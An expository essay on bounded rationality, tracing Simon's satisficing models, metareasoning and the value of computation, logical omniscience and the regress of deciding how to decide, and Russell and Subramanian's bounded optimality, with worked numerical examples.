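Simon's 1955 paper is about the agent, and he promised a sequel about the environment. In that sequel, his 1956 paper, he imagines a very simple organism whose only need is food. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains* treats the energy this organism needs to survive as its aspiration level. When its energy is below that level, the organism explores until it sees food and then goes to eat it, and when its energy is above that level, it rests.

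Simon placed the organism in a branching maze and calculated its chance of finding the next meal in time. Four quantities determine the answer:

- p, the proportion of branch points that have food;
- d, the number of paths leading on from each point;
- v, how many moves ahead the organism can see;
- H, how many moves it can make between meals before it starves.

Each move brings dᵛ new points into view, and the chance that none of them has food is (1 − p) raised to the power dᵛ. Once the organism sees food it needs v moves to reach it, so it has H − v moves in which to look. Its chance of survival from one meal to the next is therefore

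P = 1 − (1 − p)^((H − v)dᵛ).

Suppose one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths leave each point, and the organism sees three moves ahead and can make 103 moves between meals. It will see 100,000 new points in that time, and its chance of starving is about 1 in 22,000. If it can store enough energy for another 33 moves, the chance falls to about 1 in 600,000. If instead it can see four moves ahead, the chance falls to about 1 in 10⁴³.

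The organism can do this without planning a route or comparing heaps of food because its surroundings suit it. Better eyesight helps enormously because of the maze, where each extra move of vision multiplies the number of visible points by ten. On open ground, a creature that sees a third further sees only about a third more new ground with each step. Even so, *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer simulation, illustrates that vision and direct movement matter a good deal where food is rare.

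Simon then gave the organism further needs, such as water. It can keep a store for each need and act on whichever is running low. If the stores are large and supplies are reasonably common, it has time to refill them all and never has to know how much water a unit of food is worth. Simon concluded that such an organism needs no overall utility function. His argument is sound for the environments he described. But in a drought, the organism might have time to reach either the food or the water but not both, and if both stores are low, the rule of acting on whichever is low does not determine where it should go. An observer could still rank the two routes by the chance of survival, but this would not put the organism's own needs on a single scale.

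Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, notes that Simon saw a resemblance between this account and the robots of the neurophysiologist Grey Walter, small machines that navigated with very simple circuits. Miłkowski argues that Simon's models always combine the agent's inner workings with the structure of its environment. The inner workings matter because they stay the same when the agent moves to a new environment, where a rule that used to work well may fail.

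### Substantive and procedural rationality

By 1976 Simon had named the two standards that his earlier papers contrasted. Behaviour is substantively rational when it is appropriate for achieving given goals under given conditions, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation.

Simon's example of substantive rationality is the problem of finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. The prices and nutrient contents of the foods determine the answer, regardless of who works it out or how. An economist who assumes that people find such answers can predict their behaviour from their goals and circumstances alone, without psychology. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, also has a correct answer, but when there are many cities, no existing method is sure to find it in a reasonable time. Simon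 thought that a theory of rationality for problems like this should be about efficient methods for finding good solutions.

A choice can be substantively rational without being procedurally rational, and vice versa. A salesman who picks a route by throwing dice might happen on the shortest one, which would be a good result from a foolish procedure. Another who uses the best known method may end up with a route two per cent too long, even though his procedure was rational.

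In business planning, Simon saw two ways to make a hard problem manageable. Planners can simplify the problem until they can calculate its optimum, or keep the realistic problem and accept a satisfactory answer. Simon counted both methods as satisficing. He had used the first himself, with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth, in work on how much a factory should produce when demand fluctuates. They assumed that costs follow a quadratic formula, which made the best production level easy to compute. They believed the model's optimum would be a good decision in the factory, even though they did not think real costs were exactly quadratic. Muth drew a different lesson from the same mathematics, and this lesson helped inspire his theory of rational expectations, which in Simon's view assumes more rationality than the classical theory did.

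### Selling a house

Many economists accept everything so far but deny that it amounts to a new theory. In their view, searching takes time and money, a rational agent accounts for those costs, and "good enough" is simply the point where further search is no longer worthwhile. The classic source is George Stigler's 1961 paper on the economics of information, which used the purchase of a second-hand car as its example. As Simon described it, Stigler's buyer searches until the marginal return from further search equals its cost.

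Simon had worked out a case of this kind in an appendix to the 1955 paper. A seller receives offers day by day and sets an acceptance price each morning. Simon proved that the best acceptance price for any day equals the amount she can expect to get if she does not sell that day and acts optimally afterwards. If she must sell by a certain date, she can calculate the prices by working backwards from the last day.

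Suppose she receives one offer a day for four days, every price between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and she must take the last offer if she has refused the others. On day four she can expect $15,000, so on day three she should accept anything above $15,000. Half of all offers are that high and they average $17,500, so at the start of day three she can expect 0.5 × $17,500 + 0.5 × $15,000 = $16,250. That figure becomes her acceptance price for day two, and the same calculation then gives her acceptance price for day one.

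| Day | Acceptance price | Chance the offer is high enough | Average of the offers she would accept | Expected sale price at the start of the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | any | 1 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| 3 | $15,000 | 0.5 | $17,500 | $16,250 |
| 2 | $16,250 | 0.375 | $18,125 | $16,953 |
| 1 | $16,953 | 0.305 | $18,477 | $17,417 |

A seller who decides that $17,000 is good enough, and keeps to that for the first three days, can expect about $17,300, which is $117 less than the optimum. If either seller could see all four offers before choosing, she could expect $18,000. Having to answer each offer as it arrives therefore costs the optimal seller $583, much more than the satisficer loses by using a crude rule.

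Her success depends on the figure she picked, as it would for anyone who keeps one threshold for the first three days:

| Fixed threshold | Expected sale price |
|---|---|
| $15,000 | $17,188 |
| $16,300 (the best fixed threshold) | $17,362 |
| $17,000 | $17,300 |
| $18,000 | $16,952 |
| $19,000 | $16,220 |

An aspiration anywhere from $15,000 to $17,000 does well. A seller who holds out for $19,000 loses about $1,200 compared with the optimum, so she needs a way to find out that her aspiration is too high.

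### Is satisficing optimal search in disguise?

The economists' case is stronger if the seller has no deadline but must pay to wait. Suppose each further day on the market costs her $450. If she refuses $17,000, the next offer has a 0.3 chance of beating it, by $1,500 on average when it does, so the expected gain from waiting another day is 0.3 × $1,500 = $450, which equals the cost. A fixed threshold of $17,000 is then the optimal policy, so an onlooker could not tell the satisficer from the optimizer.

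But the same calculation can make any threshold between $10,000 and $20,000 optimal if the cost of waiting is chosen afterwards. Accepting $15,000 is optimal if waiting costs $1,250 a day, and holding out for $19,000 is optimal if it costs $50. Calling a threshold optimal therefore explains nothing unless the cost is measured independently. The two theories do make different predictions, which experiments on people can test. If the cost of waiting falls from $450 to $50 a day, an optimizer should raise her price from $17,000 to $19,000 at once, while a seller whose aspirations depend only on how easily she finds acceptable offers has no reason to change hers.

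In 1976 Simon accepted that satisficing can formally be treated as optimizing if one adds a cost of computation and a return from it. In his Nobel lecture he also allowed that aspiration levels that adapt to experience might, in long-run equilibrium, lead to the same choices as optimal search. But he did not accept that agents therefore do the optimal calculation, or that they should try to. According to the appendix, the seller needs practically complete information about the probabilities of all future offers to carry out the plan with a price for each day. A seller without it makes do with "a more bumbling kind of rationality". She assumes there is some price at which she could certainly sell in the end, starts with a high acceptance price, and adjusts it as she watches the offers.

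Suppose a seller believes that offers range from $15,000 to $25,000, when they really range from $10,000 to $20,000. The optimal plan given her beliefs sets acceptance prices of $21,953, $21,250 and $20,000. No offer will reach them, so she sells on the last day for $15,000 on average. A second seller shares the mistaken belief and starts at $22,000, but lowers her acceptance price by $3,000 after each day without a sale. She gets about $16,530 on average, without calculating any probabilities. A more sophisticated optimizer would start with probabilities for the different markets she might be in and revise them after each day's offer. She would probably do better than both sellers if her starting probabilities were sensible, but her method takes more knowledge and calculation than the original plan.

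*Embodied Heuristics* sides with Simon, objecting that economists turned bounded rationality into optimization under constraints when his real subject was choice by agents who do not know the probabilities. This reading of Simon is largely right, but it does not show that he could do without the classical standard. The threshold of $17,000 looks good because we can compare its $17,300 with an optimum of $17,417, and we call $19,000 a mistake for the same reason. Simon conceded in 1955 that to decide which of two procedures is more rational, we usually have to construct a broader criterion that treats both as approximations. Satisficing gives the seller a method she can follow, and someone who knows the market better can still use expected value to judge how well it works.

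In Simon's view, adding search costs to the classical theory also made the agent's problem harder. The seller in the original problem only had to compare prices. Once search costs are included, she must estimate the costs and benefits of looking further, which also takes time and effort.

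## Counting the cost of deliberation

Other researchers took on the harder problem that Simon wanted to avoid. They kept the maximization of expected utility but included deliberation costs in the calculation. I. J. Good called ordinary maximization type I rationality. In 1971 he defined type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in Russell and Subramanian, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*). A type II agent may knowingly settle for a slightly worse action when the improvement wouldn't justify the deliberation needed to find a better one.

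In artificial intelligence, Eric Horvitz took up the idea in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), which traced Good's distinction to a 1952 paper. Horvitz worked on medical decisions and worried that simple satisficing rules might do far worse than a more careful analysis could, especially when the stakes are high. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a general account in *Do the Right Thing* (1991). According to Furcy's (1999) summary of its first chapter, a computation is an action with its own value. It takes time, and it may lead the agent to prefer a different action in the outside world. Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop.

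### What a computation is worth

The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the final choice, minus its cost. Suppose an agent must choose between option A, worth 10, and option B, equally likely to be worth 4 or 12. B is worth 8 on average, so an agent that chooses at once takes A.

Now suppose a computation would reveal what B is worth. If the answer is 12, the agent switches to B and gains 2. If the answer is 4, it keeps A and gains nothing. It can therefore expect 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 10 = 11, which is 1 more than it would get without the computation. In general, for two options,

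value of computation = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]) − cost,

where E stands for the expected value and the computation reveals exactly what both options are worth. If this computation costs 0.6, its value is 0.4 and the agent should run it. If it costs 1.5, its value is −0.5 and the agent should take A immediately.

Liu (1999), summarizing a later chapter of Russell and Wefald's book, lists two kinds of computation that are not worth running, those that take more time than the gain justifies and those that cannot change the choice. Uncertainty about an option is therefore not enough to justify thinking about it. An option worth either 0 or 9 is more uncertain than one worth either 4 or 12, but neither 0 nor 9 would make it better than A, so the agent should not spend any time finding out which it is worth.

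### Why one step at a time fails

A natural way to use the formula is to check whether the next computation is worth running, run it if so, and check again. This can make the agent stop too early. Suppose A is still worth 10, but B is worth 8 plus two unknown amounts, each of which is +1.5 or −1.5 with equal chance. A separate computation reveals each amount.

After one computation, the agent expects B to be worth either 9.5 or 6.5. Both are below 10, so learning one amount never changes the choice. After both computations, B turns out to be worth 11 a quarter of the time, and the agent then gains 1 by switching. Learning both amounts is therefore worth 0.25 before costs. If each computation costs 0.1, the agent's plans compare as follows:

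| Plan | Expected gain from a better choice | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn one amount, then choose | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Learn both amounts, then choose | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Learn one amount, and the other only if the first is +1.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

An agent that judges one step at a time takes A immediately and misses the best plan. It can also overvalue computation by adding up the values of separate computations. If two methods would each reveal B's value in the original example, each method is worth 1 before costs, but running both is worth only 1.

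To avoid these mistakes, the agent has to compare whole plans for thinking. With 20 possible computations, it could run more than a million different sets, before it considers their order or lets later steps depend on earlier answers. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best computations is often harder than the original decision.

Russell and Subramanian also find a gap in the definition of type II rationality. They picture one machine that does the thinking and another that controls it. In chess, the first examines positions and the second selects which positions to examine. On their reading, a type II agent makes the best possible use of the first machine for each decision. But the second machine may need a great deal of computation to achieve this, and the definition does not count that computation. Good proposed a fairly simple and nearly practical way of controlling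 the search in chess, although Russell and Subramanian describe it as far from optimal.

### Answers that improve with time

Metareasoning is easier to apply when the agent can stop at any moment and still have a usable answer. Anytime algorithms, which Horvitz called flexible, return an answer whenever they are interrupted, and the answer tends to improve the longer they run.

Chess programs use a simple method called iterative deepening. The program searches one move ahead, then starts again and searches two moves ahead, then three. If time runs out, it plays the best move from the last search it completed. With about 32 choices at each move, all the shallower searches together add only about 3% to the computation needed for the deepest one.

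Horvitz noted that complexity theorists had focused almost exclusively on the resources needed to run an algorithm to completion, as if an unfinished answer were worth nothing. But a doctor can often make a decision with a partial answer. Suppose treating a patient brings a benefit of 7 if the patient has a disease and does harm of 3 if not. The doctor should treat if the probability p of disease satisfies 7p > 3(1 − p), which means p > 0.3. An algorithm that starts by placing p between 0.1 and 0.9 and narrows this to between 0.35 and 0.8 can stop there, even though the range is still wide, because every probability in it favors treatment.

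In Horvitz's main example, a computer monitors an intensive-care patient who has trouble breathing. It can choose between methods of estimating the probability of a disease. More computation makes the estimate more precise and the choice of treatment better, but the patient suffers while the computer works. Horvitz multiplied the value of the treatment choice by a factor that falls from 1 towards 0 as time passes. The product rises and then falls, and the computer should act when the product peaks.

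Horvitz drew the curves without numbers, but invented ones show how the calculation works. Suppose a stored rule gives a treatment worth 30 immediately. After one, two, three, four and five minutes, a thorough method gives treatments worth 25, 60, 80, 90 and 95 if the delay did no harm, and a quick method gives treatments worth 50, 62, 68, 70 and 71. The best choice depends on how much of that value survives each minute of delay:

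| Share of value kept each minute | Thorough method at its best | Quick method at its best | Stored rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | **59, after 4 minutes** | 50, after 2 minutes | 30 |
| 0.7 | 29, after 2 minutes | **35, after 1 minute** | 30 |
| 0.5 | 15, after 2 minutes | 25, after 1 minute | **30** |

As the emergency becomes more urgent, the computer should switch from the thorough method to the quick one and then to the stored rule. To do this, it needs a rough estimate of how fast each method's answer improves. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, by Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, develops ways to use such incomplete information and applies them in a high-stakes area of medicine.

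The computer also needs a judgement of how bad delay is, which a physician supplies beforehand in Horvitz's example. Taking the drawbacks of deliberation into account therefore does not change the goals of the decision, but someone must specify them in more detail. To decide how long to deliberate about a treatment, the computer must weigh a minute's delay against a better chance of recovery. Horvitz also counted it as a drawback if the physician could not understand the reasons for a recommendation, and no medical fact determines how serious that drawback is.

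### Savage's digit of π

All these calculations assume that an agent can be uncertain about the result of a computation. The standard theory rules out such uncertainty when the computation only works out the consequences of what the agent already knows. Savage raised the problem in 1967 with the example of a person betting on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory would require the person to compute the digit even if the computation cost more than the prize.

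Suppose a ticket costs 50 cents and pays $10 if the billionth decimal digit of π is 7. A buyer who has not computed the digit might give each of the ten digits a chance of 1/10. The ticket is then worth $1 on average, so buying it brings an expected profit of 50 cents. If she computed the digit first, she would buy the ticket only if it was a winner, for an expected profit of 0.1 × $9.50 = 95 cents. The computation would add 45 cents to her expected profit, so she should not spend a dollar on it.

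The theory does not allow her to use the figure of 1/10, although doing so seems sensible. The digit follows from the definition of π, so the axioms of probability require her to be certain that it is 7 or certain that it is not. An agent that obeyed the axioms would already know every such fact, so it would gain nothing from purely logical computation. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience.

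Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he added in a draft that he was inclined to believe it would but could not demonstrate it. Good's answer, published in 1983, was to imagine an accomplice who knows the digit of π but has withheld some of the information. The axioms allow uncertainty about what the accomplice knows, but this replaces the question about π with one about another person.

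Other researchers have kept logical omniscience as the ideal and measured how far an agent's probabilities depart from it. A more radical answer is to count an outcome as possible until the agent discovers that it is impossible. Thinking then has value because it rules out outcomes that the agent had not realized were impossible. But the agent may also accept bets that lose in every case that is really possible, which Savage's axioms were supposed to prevent.

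### Deciding how long to decide

Even an agent that can assign odds to the results of its own computations needs time to decide whether a computation is worth running. In the first example, it has to work out that the computation is worth 1 before costs. It could first estimate whether that calculation is worthwhile, but the estimate takes time too, and so on without end.

If each estimate took a tenth as long as the calculation it was about, even an endless series of them would add only about 11% to the time needed for the original computation. But there is no general reason to expect an estimate to take less time than the calculation it is about, and in practice it often takes more. An agent that must justify every estimate before making it can also never start. Horvitz acknowledged the danger in a note, writing that designers would often have to use experiments or rules of thumb to limit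 the effort spent on metareasoning.

The regress is also a problem for economists who build models of limited agents. An economist may explain someone's poor choices by the time and effort needed to find better ones, and then assume that the same person chooses the best way of deciding. Barton Lipman asked in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) whether such a model is self-contradictory. In his example, an agent can take $100 or accept a mystery prize, which is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent knows the number but not whether it is prime.

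If the agent thinks that both answers are equally likely, a test of the number is worth $50 before costs. But the agent can also consider how common primes are, which takes less work than a test. Only about one in 1,150 numbers of that length is prime, so if someone picked the number at random, a test is worth only about nine cents and the agent should take the prize without one. The agent may not know this fact, or may not know that looking it up would be useful. A full model of the agent's choice has to include the option of looking it up and the agent's uncertainty about whether that would help.

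Lipman's model starts with the set A of actions open to the agent. It then adds every way the agent could reduce its uncertainty about those actions, then every way it could reduce its uncertainty about those methods, and so on. If 𝒟(O) is the set of options produced by applying one such step to a set O, the regress is the sequence A, 𝒟(A), 𝒟(𝒟(A)) and so on. The regress ends if the sequence reaches a fixed point, which is a set O such that 𝒟(O) = O. Such a set already includes every way the agent could think further about its options.

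Lipman proved that such a fixed point always exists. Even an endless sequence of levels numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on may not reach it, but further levels can be defined after all of those, and a long enough sequence always reaches a fixed point. An economist can therefore assume without contradiction that a limited agent uses the "optimal" decision procedure.

This answers part of Savage's worry, because Lipman's model lets the agent treat logically impossible states as possible. The economist goes through the infinite sequence, while the agent picks the option that seems best to it, however mistaken that judgment may be. The model therefore gives the agent no method for deciding how long to think. Lipman argues that any choice that is not pure whim must be explained this way. But an economist who can attribute any perceptions to the agent can make almost any choice count as optimal, just as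 a suitable cost of waiting can make almost any acceptance price optimal for the house seller.

### Ways of stopping

In practice an agent has to stop the regress somewhere, and the simplest way is to follow a fixed rule, such as thinking for three minutes about every chess move. In *Why Bounded Rationality?*, a survey of the economic literature, Conlisk (1996) defends the use of such rules. Rules of thumb can lead to systematic errors, but they often give an adequate answer with little effort when a more elaborate method would take too much. Conlisk holds that accounting for the time and effort of deliberation extends economic reasoning rather than departing from it. But an agent following a fixed rule spends as much effort on problems where thinking cannot help as on those where it can.

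Suppose half the problems an agent faces are like the first example, where B is worth 4 or 12. In the other half, B is worth 4 or 8, so learning its value never changes the choice. Finding out what B is worth reduces the agent's payoff by 0.6, and the two kinds of problem look very similar.

| Policy | Average gain per problem |
|---|---|
| Never compute | 0 |
| Always compute | −0.10 |
| First work out which kind of problem it is, at a cost of 0.1 | 0.10 |
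| Use a learned cue that identifies the kind correctly nine times in ten, at no cost | 0.15 |

Metareasoning is worthwhile here because working out the kind of problem takes only 0.1 off the agent's utility. If it took off 0.25, the agent would do better never to think.

A learned policy can beat explicit metareasoning because recognizing a familiar kind of problem takes very little time. But the policy depends on regularities in the agent's experience. Metareasoning likewise works, according to Furcy's summary of Russell and Wefald, because some computations are worth more than others, and the agent must be able to learn or predict which. A policy learned in one environment can therefore fail in another. If the share of problems where computation helps fell from one in two to one in ten, following the cue in the table would lose the agent about 0.02 per problem. The agent also has to make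 some poor decisions while it is learning and decide how long to keep learning.

The remaining way is for a designer to do the thinking in advance. If an engineer spends effort worth 10,000 on a system that will make a million decisions, that comes to 0.01 per decision. Horvitz suggested that a medical system could also use its idle time to prepare and store responses to emergencies that are likely, serious or urgent. A prepared response is fast, but it may be wrong for a patient whose condition nobody foresaw. The engineer must also decide when to stop designing, although she usually has more time than the machine will. Russell and Subramanian extend this approach from stored responses to the whole program the machine runs.

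## Bounded optimality and the choice of programs

A designer who does the thinking in advance has to choose a whole program, which will make every decision the machine faces. Russell and Subramanian based their 1995 definition of rationality on this choice. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program scores at least as well as any other program its machine could run. Horvitz had used the term in 1987, and Russell and Wefald had defined it informally in 1991. The 1995 paper added exact definitions and proved that some simple agents meet them.

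### Four candidate standards

Russell and Subramanian compare four properties that researchers in artificial intelligence might want their systems to have. A timed chess game shows how these properties differ.

| Standard | What it requires | In chess with a clock |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Always take the action with the highest expected utility | Play the best move every time, without delay |
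| Calculative rationality | Eventually return the action that was best when deliberation began | Find the best move, perhaps long after losing on time |
| Metalevel rationality | For each decision, carry out the best possible set of computations and then act | Examine whichever positions lead to the best choice of move in the time available |
| Bounded optimality | Run a program that no other program for the same machine outscores | Do as well on average as any program the computer can hold |

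Much early research in artificial intelligence aimed at calculative rationality. Researchers designed programs that would give the right answer in principle, then looked for ways to speed them up. A chess program that searched every line to the end would meet this standard, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Russell and Subramanian suspected that such programs were poor starting points for good bounded agents, but acknowledged that they had not proved it.

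Metalevel rationality, a reading of Good's type II rationality, leaves out the cost of choosing which computations to run. It coincides with bounded optimality if a designer builds an agent for one decision in one situation, because she can then build the best deliberation into the program. But most agents face many situations, and one program of limited size has to handle them all. A program can also save work by storing and reusing results. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that AIXI, the ideal agent that no computer can run, leaves out these savings because its definition ignores the agent's own computation.

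Game theorists had already found that choosing programs can give different results from choosing actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If two players with unlimited reasoning know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. In 1985 Abraham Neyman found that a nearly cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are simple machines whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. A very small machine, for example, cannot plan to defect in round 100 because it cannot count that far. Russell and Subramanian regard this as a bounded optimality result in which the limit is on memory instead of speed.

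### Agent functions and agent programs

The formal definition of bounded optimality depends on the distinction between an agent's behavior and the program that produces it. An agent function assigns an action to every possible history of percepts, the inputs the agent receives. An agent program runs on an architecture, a fixed machine that carries out a limited number of instructions in each time step. The architecture produces an action at every step, but this may be a null action while the program is still working.

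Suppose a letter arrives at a mail-sorting machine whose program takes seven seconds to read the address. The sorter's agent function is to do nothing for seven seconds and then send the letter to a bin. A program that sent the letter to the same bin after two seconds would implement a different agent function. The difference matters if the next letter arrives after five seconds, when the slower program is still reading the first.

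The feasible set, Feasible(M), contains the agent functions that some program can implement on a machine M. Every program that runs on M implements an agent function, but many agent functions cannot be implemented by any program on M. Feasibility is stricter than computability because the program must give the right output at the right time, not just eventually. In chess, the best agent function gives the correct move in every position before its clock runs out. A program that searches every line to the end may be able to compute those moves, but it implements a different function because it runs out of time while searching.

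A utility function U then gives a number to each complete history of the environment's states. The value V(f, E) of an agent function f in an environment E is the utility of the history it produces there. If the designer does not know which environment the agent will face, she gives each a probability p(E) and takes the average:

V(f, **E**) = Σ p(E) V(f, E),

where **E** is the set of possible environments. A perfectly rational agent has the function with the highest value among all agent functions:

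f_opt = argmax V(f, **E**), over every f.

A bounded-optimal agent has the program with the highest value among those its machine can run. If L_M is the set of those programs,

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over every l in L_M.

The designer maximizes the same quantity under both definitions, which differ only in the options the designer may choose from. Under the second, the machine can carry out the chosen option because every option is a program for that machine.

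The utility function in these definitions is external to both the agent and its environment. According to Russell and Subramanian, it "defines the problem to be solved by the designer of the agent". An agent may represent the function explicitly, but the definition does not require it to. For example, the designer of a mail sorter may score a correct delivery 1 and a wrong one 0, and use those scores to choose a program. The finished program can consist entirely of instructions for recognizing digits. It can be bounded-optimal without containing the scores or comparing the value of different deliveries.

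### Three procedures under time pressure

Russell and Subramanian work out the best program for a very simple kind of agent. It faces a series of separate problems, such as letters to sort, and has a stock of decision procedures that each recommend an action. Every procedure has a run time and a quality, which is the expected reward from following its recommendation. Their example has three procedures:

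- Quick takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2.
- Middle takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5.
- Slow takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7.

The best program depends on how time affects the reward. If the agent must act by a known deadline, it should run the best procedure that finishes in time. If each second lowers the reward by a fixed amount, as when a taxi is waiting, it should run the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that loss. In the last row of the table, the deadline is uncertain. It is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds, and an agent that has no answer when it falls scores 0.

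| Time pressure | Quick | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline at 6 seconds | 0.20 | **0.50** | 0 |
| Deadline at 8 seconds | 0.20 | 0.50 | **0.70** |
| Cost of 0.05 a second | 0.10 | 0.25 | **0.35** |
| Cost of 0.12 a second | **−0.04** | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| Deadline at random between 0 and 10 seconds | 0.16 | **0.25** | 0.21 |

Each procedure gains 0.1 in quality for every second it runs. If the time penalty is less than 0.1 per second, the longest procedure is best. If the penalty is 0.12 per second, all three lose more than they gain, so an agent that has to run one should pick Quick. If the agent may also do nothing, for a score of 0, it should do nothing.

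With a random deadline, running several procedures in a row can help, because the agent has an early answer to fall back on. Russell and Subramanian assume that a signal announces the deadline. They call this signal a herald, and the agent responds to it at once with the best answer it has so far. If the agent runs Quick and then Middle, it has Quick's answer after two seconds and Middle's after seven. The deadline falls between those times with probability 0.5 and after them with probability 0.3, so the program scores

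0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Adding Slow at the end changes nothing, because it would finish after 14 seconds. Middle alone also scores 0.25. Running Quick first gives the agent an answer of quality 0.2 for five seconds but delays Middle's answer of quality 0.5 by two seconds, and these effects cancel. If Quick had quality 0.3, the two procedures together would score 0.30 and beat any procedure run alone.

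The fallback is useful only if the agent gets a warning. Without one, an agent that ran both procedures before acting would act after seven seconds and score 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, while Middle alone would still score 0.25. Russell and Subramanian do not analyze deadlines that come without warning. Their example of such a deadline is a researcher who keeps improving a paper while someone else may be about to publish the same result.

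### Building the best sequence

A designer can check every sequence of three procedures by hand, but with 40 she needs a better method. Russell and Subramanian prove that at least one best sequence runs its procedures in order of increasing quality. A worse answer is no use to an agent that already has a better one, so the designer can remove any procedure that follows a better one. She then only has to decide which procedures to include, but 40 procedures still allow about a trillion combinations.

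She can avoid checking them all by building up a table. Let S(i, t) be the highest value of any sequence that ends with procedure i finishing at time t. If the procedure before it was k, then adding i raises the quality of the answer from qₖ to qᵢ, and this gain counts only if the deadline falls after t. The table therefore follows the rule

S(i, t) = max over k of [S(k, t − tᵢ) + (qᵢ − qₖ) × (probability that the deadline is after t)],

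where tᵢ is the run time of procedure i. In the example, Quick alone is worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Adding Middle, which then finishes at seven seconds, contributes (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.09, which brings the total to 0.25.

The number of steps is proportional to n²L, where n is the number of procedures and L is their total run time. For 40 procedures that take from 1 to 40 seconds, n²L is about 1.3 million. Faster methods exist when the deadline follows a uniform or exponential distribution.

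The designer may have to learn the procedures and their qualities from experience. Russell and Subramanian show that if each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same run time, and each estimate of quality is within ε_q of the truth, the finished program scores at most ε + 2ε_q less than the best. For example, errors of 0.02 and 0.01 reduce the score by at most 0.04. The designer does this learning before the agent starts work, and the result assumes that the agent's later problems come from the same distribution as those used for learning.

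### The mail-sorting simulation

Russell and Subramanian then tested the method in a simulated mail-sorting plant. A machine scans the address on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It scores 1 for a correct delivery and 0 for a wrong one. It can also reject a letter immediately for an intermediate score, so every program has a fallback.

In the simulation, the designer could choose from 40 neural networks with run times from 1 to 40 seconds. A network running for t seconds was assumed to read an address correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% for one second, 93% for three and more than 99% for six. Letters arrived at random intervals. The simulation compared the best sequence of networks with the best single network and with two simpler policies, one using networks that would finish before the next letter arrived in 50% of cases and the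 other using networks that would do so in 90%.

The best sequence and the best single network both did the most useful work when letters arrived at about six a minute, and at that rate the sequence beat the single network by about 7% on the same hardware. When letters arrived more slowly, the sequence's advantage came mainly from rejecting fewer of them, because a short network had often produced an answer before a longer one finished. The 50% policy was about as good as the best single network when letters came every two seconds or less, but far worse when the average gap was above five seconds.

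A further test kept the average gap between letters at 20 seconds but changed how much the gaps varied. As arrivals became less predictable, the single network fell further behind the sequence, which performed about equally well throughout. Russell and Subramanian infer that a bounded agent in a changeable environment should have several increasingly sophisticated default responses. The simulation supports this for agents that work as their model assumes. The 7% figure is less informative about real mail sorting, because the simulation calculated accuracy from a formula instead of measuring it in real networks.

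### A looser standard

A small change in the machine can change which program is best. Complexity theorists face a similar problem when they compare algorithms, and they handle it by ignoring constant factors. A sorting algorithm that always takes twice as many steps as another counts as equally good. Russell and Subramanian adapt this idea and call the result asymptotic bounded optimality.

Suppose each environment has a measure of complexity n, and let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest score that program l gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

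V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀. Here kM is the same machine made k times faster. In other words, the program would do at least as well as any rival on the original machine if it had a faster machine, and one speed-up is enough for all the harder environments. A version of the definition with k times more memory covers limits on memory.

Traditional optimal algorithms are the programs that meet this standard in the special case where only correct answers score and faster ones score more. The standard also covers programs that decide when to stop and give a less accurate answer.

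The constant k lets a program meet the looser standard even if it does badly on the original machine. On a machine 3.5 times faster, Slow finishes in two seconds, and no program on the original machine can have an answer sooner. Slow alone would therefore do at least as well as every rival at any deadline, which is enough to meet the standard, even though it scores 0 at six seconds on the original machine. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with such a program unless k were enormous, but their definition sets no limit on k.

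### A universal program

A designer may also not know how much time the agent will have. Russell and Subramanian show how to build a single universal program that copes with any time pressure if the machine is a few times faster. The designer finds the best program for each deadline of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on time units, and the universal program runs these in order. Of the three procedures, none finishes within one second, Quick is best for two and four seconds, and Slow is best for eight, so the universal program runs Quick twice and then Slow.

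On a machine four times faster, the universal program has its first answer from Quick after half a second and the answer from Slow after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, no program can have an answer before two seconds or reach quality 0.7 before seven. Therefore, no program on the original machine ever has a better answer than the universal program has on the faster one at the same time.

The factor of four comes from doubling the deadlines. Suppose a rival on the original machine has its answer after t seconds. The first deadline in the series that is at least t is less than 2t. Running every program up to and including the one for that deadline takes less than twice the deadline in total (for example, 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 is less than 16). The universal program would therefore need less than 4t seconds on the original machine, and less than t on a machine four times faster. In the example,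 a machine 2.2 times faster would be enough. If the component programs meet only the looser standard, and the worst of them needs a machine k times faster, the universal program needs one 4k times faster.

The program also needs a stopping rule. If a herald announces the deadline, the program stops then and gives its best answer so far. When the time pressure is predictable, as when an answer loses a fixed amount of value each second, the designer has to supply an aspiration level, which is the quality that the best program on the original machine reaches by the time it acts. The universal program stops as soon as it has an answer at least that good. Simon's house seller could also stop at the first acceptable offer, but she adjusted her threshold as she learned about the market, whereas the designer has to calculate the threshold from the best program for that particular time pressure.

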